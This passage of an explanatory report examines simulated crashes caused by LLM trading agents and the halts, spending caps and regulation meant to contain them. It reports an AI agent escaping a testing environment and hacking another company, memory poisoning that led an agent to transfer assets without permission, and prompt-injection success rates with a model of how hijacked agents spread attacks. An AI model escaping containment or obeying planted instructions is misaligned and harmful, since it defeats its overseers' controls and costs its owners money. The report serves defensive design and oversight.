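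Corroboration completely prevented the crash caused by the headline but had no effect when agents reacted to prices. If another outlet copied the headline and misled half of the 400 agents, 88 per cent of runs still crashed. A check on the source's name would probably have passed all four real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

### The price of the freeze in false halts

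The freeze normally triggers when the price falls by more than three standard deviations of its usual movement over 60 seconds. In the simulation, random noise of one cent a second adds up to about 8 cents over a minute, so three standard deviations is a fall of roughly 23 cents. One agent's 300-share sale moves the price by about 12 cents, so two agents that happen to sell at nearly the same moment could cause a false halt.

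The table shows the average number of false halts in an hour without a shock, again with 400 agents. Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, it also gives the approximate time the agents spend frozen.

| Threshold | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 0.6 halts, 6 minutes | 2.4 halts, 24 minutes |
| Five standard deviations | 0.2 halts, 2 minutes | 1.5 halts, 15 minutes |

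Gemini's agents caused more false halts because they bought after small falls and so moved the price more. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced protection only slightly. With the hard limits also on, the deepest fall in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of what it was without agents. The higher threshold looks better for DeepSeek agents, but it would still leave Gemini agents frozen a quarter of the time. An operator of Gemini agents might do better to shorten the freeze or change how the agents trade.

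A halt after true bad news could trap investors in a falling share. The researchers tested this by cutting the share's real value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their owners did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than investors who held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. The halt therefore helped the agents' owners in this market. It would help less if the true value kept falling, because the owners could not sell.

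### Stopping an agent instead of selling its shares

A stop-loss is a common way to protect one investor by selling automatically when the price reaches a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt at a 3 per cent loss with a stop-loss at the same level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

The agents' stop-loss levels were close together, so the first sales pushed the price down to the next agents' levels, and their sales triggered more. The sales were also immediate instead of spread over four minutes. In the simulated market, each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004, so selling all 120,000 of the agents' shares at once would lower it by about $48. The stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so even with it on, the 2010-style crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

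When many agents hold the same share, a hard limit that only stops trading is the better safe state. It leaves each investor holding a losing position, but it doesn't add to the selling.

Loss limits are harder to calculate for options, which Robinhood opened to its customers' agents in July 2026. Suppose an agent sells a contract that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It collects $1 a share for the pair, so the most it can lose is $400. If it leaves out the second contract because of false text it has read, it can lose up to $9,900. A limit on order size would not catch this. The software has to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before it sends the order.

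### How far the simulation can be trusted

The crashes depend partly on the agents acting within the same four minutes. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Real agents act at different times and hold different shares, so it would take more of them to cause a crash than the main results suggest.

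Crashing the price would also take more agents in a busier market than in the main experiment, where the market resembles that for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

The simulation is also too optimistic because its value traders are given the share's true value of $100 and always buy below that price. Real buyers can't be sure that a headline is false, and many of them withdraw during a crash, so a real price could fall further and recover more slowly.

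Most runs used a table of the models' earlier answers instead of asking the models again. To check this method, the researchers had Luna make each decision live for ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with the table. TradingAgents now uses a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, by default, and newer models may react differently.

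The controls also applied to every agent at once. If only half of 400 agents had the freeze, the other 200 could still crash the market, since 200 uncontrolled agents crashed it in 92 per cent of runs. A broker that freezes its own customers' agents therefore can't protect them from a crash caused by another broker's agents.

### Setting bounds on payment agents

A payment agent might book a holiday or restock a fridge. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves. She said technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the payments too.

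A signed authorisation can record what the customer has agreed to let the agent buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The customer's phone creates this record and signs it with a secret key that the agent does not have. The bank checks the signature and compares every payment with the record, so the agent can't change its own permissions.

Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to £80 a week on groceries at two named supermarkets for four weeks. If the agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and tries to send £500 to a stranger, the bank refuses the payment. But similar instructions could still lead the agent to buy £80 of the wrong groceries. The signature doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase, only that she agreed to the limits.

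A spending cap matters because the model will sometimes follow a malicious instruction. Wang and Saxena cite a test in which hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10.7 per cent of cases and against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29.6 per cent. At the lower rate, an agent that meets 20 independent attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of following at least one. With a weekly cap of £80, a thief can take at most £320 in four weeks.

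Payments above a threshold can require the customer's confirmation. The right threshold depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If checking a payment costs the customer 50p worth of time and one payment in 1,000 is wrong, confirmation is worthwhile above £500. If one in 100 is wrong, perhaps because the agent is buying from unfamiliar websites, it is worthwhile above £50. The bank should show the payee and amount from its own records, since a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a thief as a hotel deposit.

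The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, proposed similar controls for financial firms in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggests that one or two people approve an agent's transactions above a certain value. It also suggests recording every transaction and preventing agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to execute the payment. The last measure is the safest, but it removes much of the reason for having a payment agent.

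Like a trading firm's limits, these controls should run outside the software they restrain. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The incident did not involve payments, but an agent with that ability might also get around a spending cap stored on its owner's computer, so the bank should enforce the cap.

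Wang and Saxena consider payments better protected than trading because agents face the same transaction limits, identity checks and fraud scoring that human payers already do. Cryptocurrency payments have fewer such protections. In research they cite, attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory and made it transfer assets without permission. Defences against malicious prompts did little to prevent this, because the agent treated the false entries as its own records.

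To halt a payment agent, the bank should cancel its authorisation instead of instructing it to stop. If the agent can pay through several services, each service has to cancel the agent's access, and Wang and Saxena consider doing this quickly enough an unsolved problem. The halt also needs a safe state. For example, if the customer's rent is due that day, the bank could still allow the usual payment to the usual landlord and block everything else.

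It is also unclear who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. Breeden named liability as one of the main issues for regulators, along with how a customer can consent to many transactions at once. UK payment firms invested more in stopping scams after the law made them reimburse victims, and making them liable for agents' errors could similarly lead them to design halts more carefully.

### What regulators have decided

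In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, including 29 per cent that were only running pilots, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Robinhood's customers may therefore be ahead of professional traders in letting agents trade.

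The FSB's June consultation recommends 12 non-binding practices. It describes a kill switch as anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the agent to people. It also says firms should give each agent an identifier, define which actions need approval, and investigate reviewers who approve everything.

JPMorgan Chase replied that it was already adapting its own rules for agents in ways that broadly matched the proposals, including circuit breakers, human overrides and escalation of higher-risk actions. GFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices based on principles and not turn its examples into detailed requirements. That request is reasonable for the amount above which a payment needs approval, since an amount that suits a large bank could be useless for a small one. It is a weaker argument against requiring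 a halt that works without the model, because every firm that lets agents trade needs one.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the section on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, CNA reported. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB now warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gains tools or receives new prompts. A firm should therefore retest its halts after such a change, even if the model is the same.

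US bank regulators have gone less far. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm that faulty or misused models can do. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement by one of the three regulators involved, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an LLM agent that makes the same lending decisions. The announcement also says that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance.

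Banks are still responsible for the systems that the guidance excludes. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for those systems. Other rules, such as Rule 15c3-5, still apply. But bankers have to work out the details themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The regulators said in April that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

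The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model. This would probably exclude a fixed cap on an agent's holding, so the guidance would cover neither the agent nor the cap.

### What a market-wide stop would have to observe

Approval rules inside one firm would not have prevented the simulated crashes, because each agent sold 300 shares, an order too small to concern any reviewer. Breeden asked whether the authorities might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a question to study, not a proposal. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of agents make them act alike.

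An exchange would have to identify which orders came from agents before it could apply such a stop. If it couldn't, it would have to stop everyone, including the buyers who would help the price recover. Brokers could label orders from the agentic accounts they offer, but some people build their own agents and connect them to ordinary accounts. The stop would miss those agents unless the broker recognised them by their behaviour.

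The agents' decisions could give an earlier signal than prices alone, which would be late and ambiguous. With 400 agents each deciding every four minutes, about 17 decide in any ten seconds. Suppose one decision in 20 is normally a sale. If 16 of those 17 agents suddenly sell the same share, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the stop could take effect before most of the others have sold. One broker might see only a few of these decisions, so someone would have to combine data from many brokers within seconds.

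The same pattern would appear after true news. To tell the difference, the operator of the stop would need to know what the agents had read and whether an independent source confirmed it. Brokers often lack this information, but model or news feed providers might have it. Collecting it would raise privacy concerns because it would reveal customers' trading strategies. A short halt could instead give people time to check the news. This seems reasonable because the freeze cost investors little after true news in the simulation.

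The authorities could also measure the danger in advance. For example, agents that use the same model might hold 120,000 shares of a company when the market can absorb only 200 shares a second without a large fall in price. If the agents sold everything within four minutes, they would sell an average of at least 500 shares a second, more than twice that limit. A broker could then limit how many of its agents trade that share at once, or stagger their decisions.

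Some failures spread through messages instead of prices. If a hijacked agent forwards a malicious message to k others, and each follows and forwards it with probability p, the average number of new victims is k × p. At the 10.7 per cent attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, a message forwarded to ten agents hijacks slightly more than one on average, which is enough to keep it spreading. A halting mechanism would therefore also have to track how many agents each message reaches. Disconnecting hijacked agents would not have helped in the simulated crashes, because none of the agents had been hijacked.

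If brokers held the agents' orders during a market-wide halt and released them all at once, 400 agents could sell 120,000 shares in the same second and trigger the kind of collapse that stop-loss orders caused. Brokers should cancel the waiting orders, correct any false headline in the agents' feeds, and let the agents resume a few at a time.
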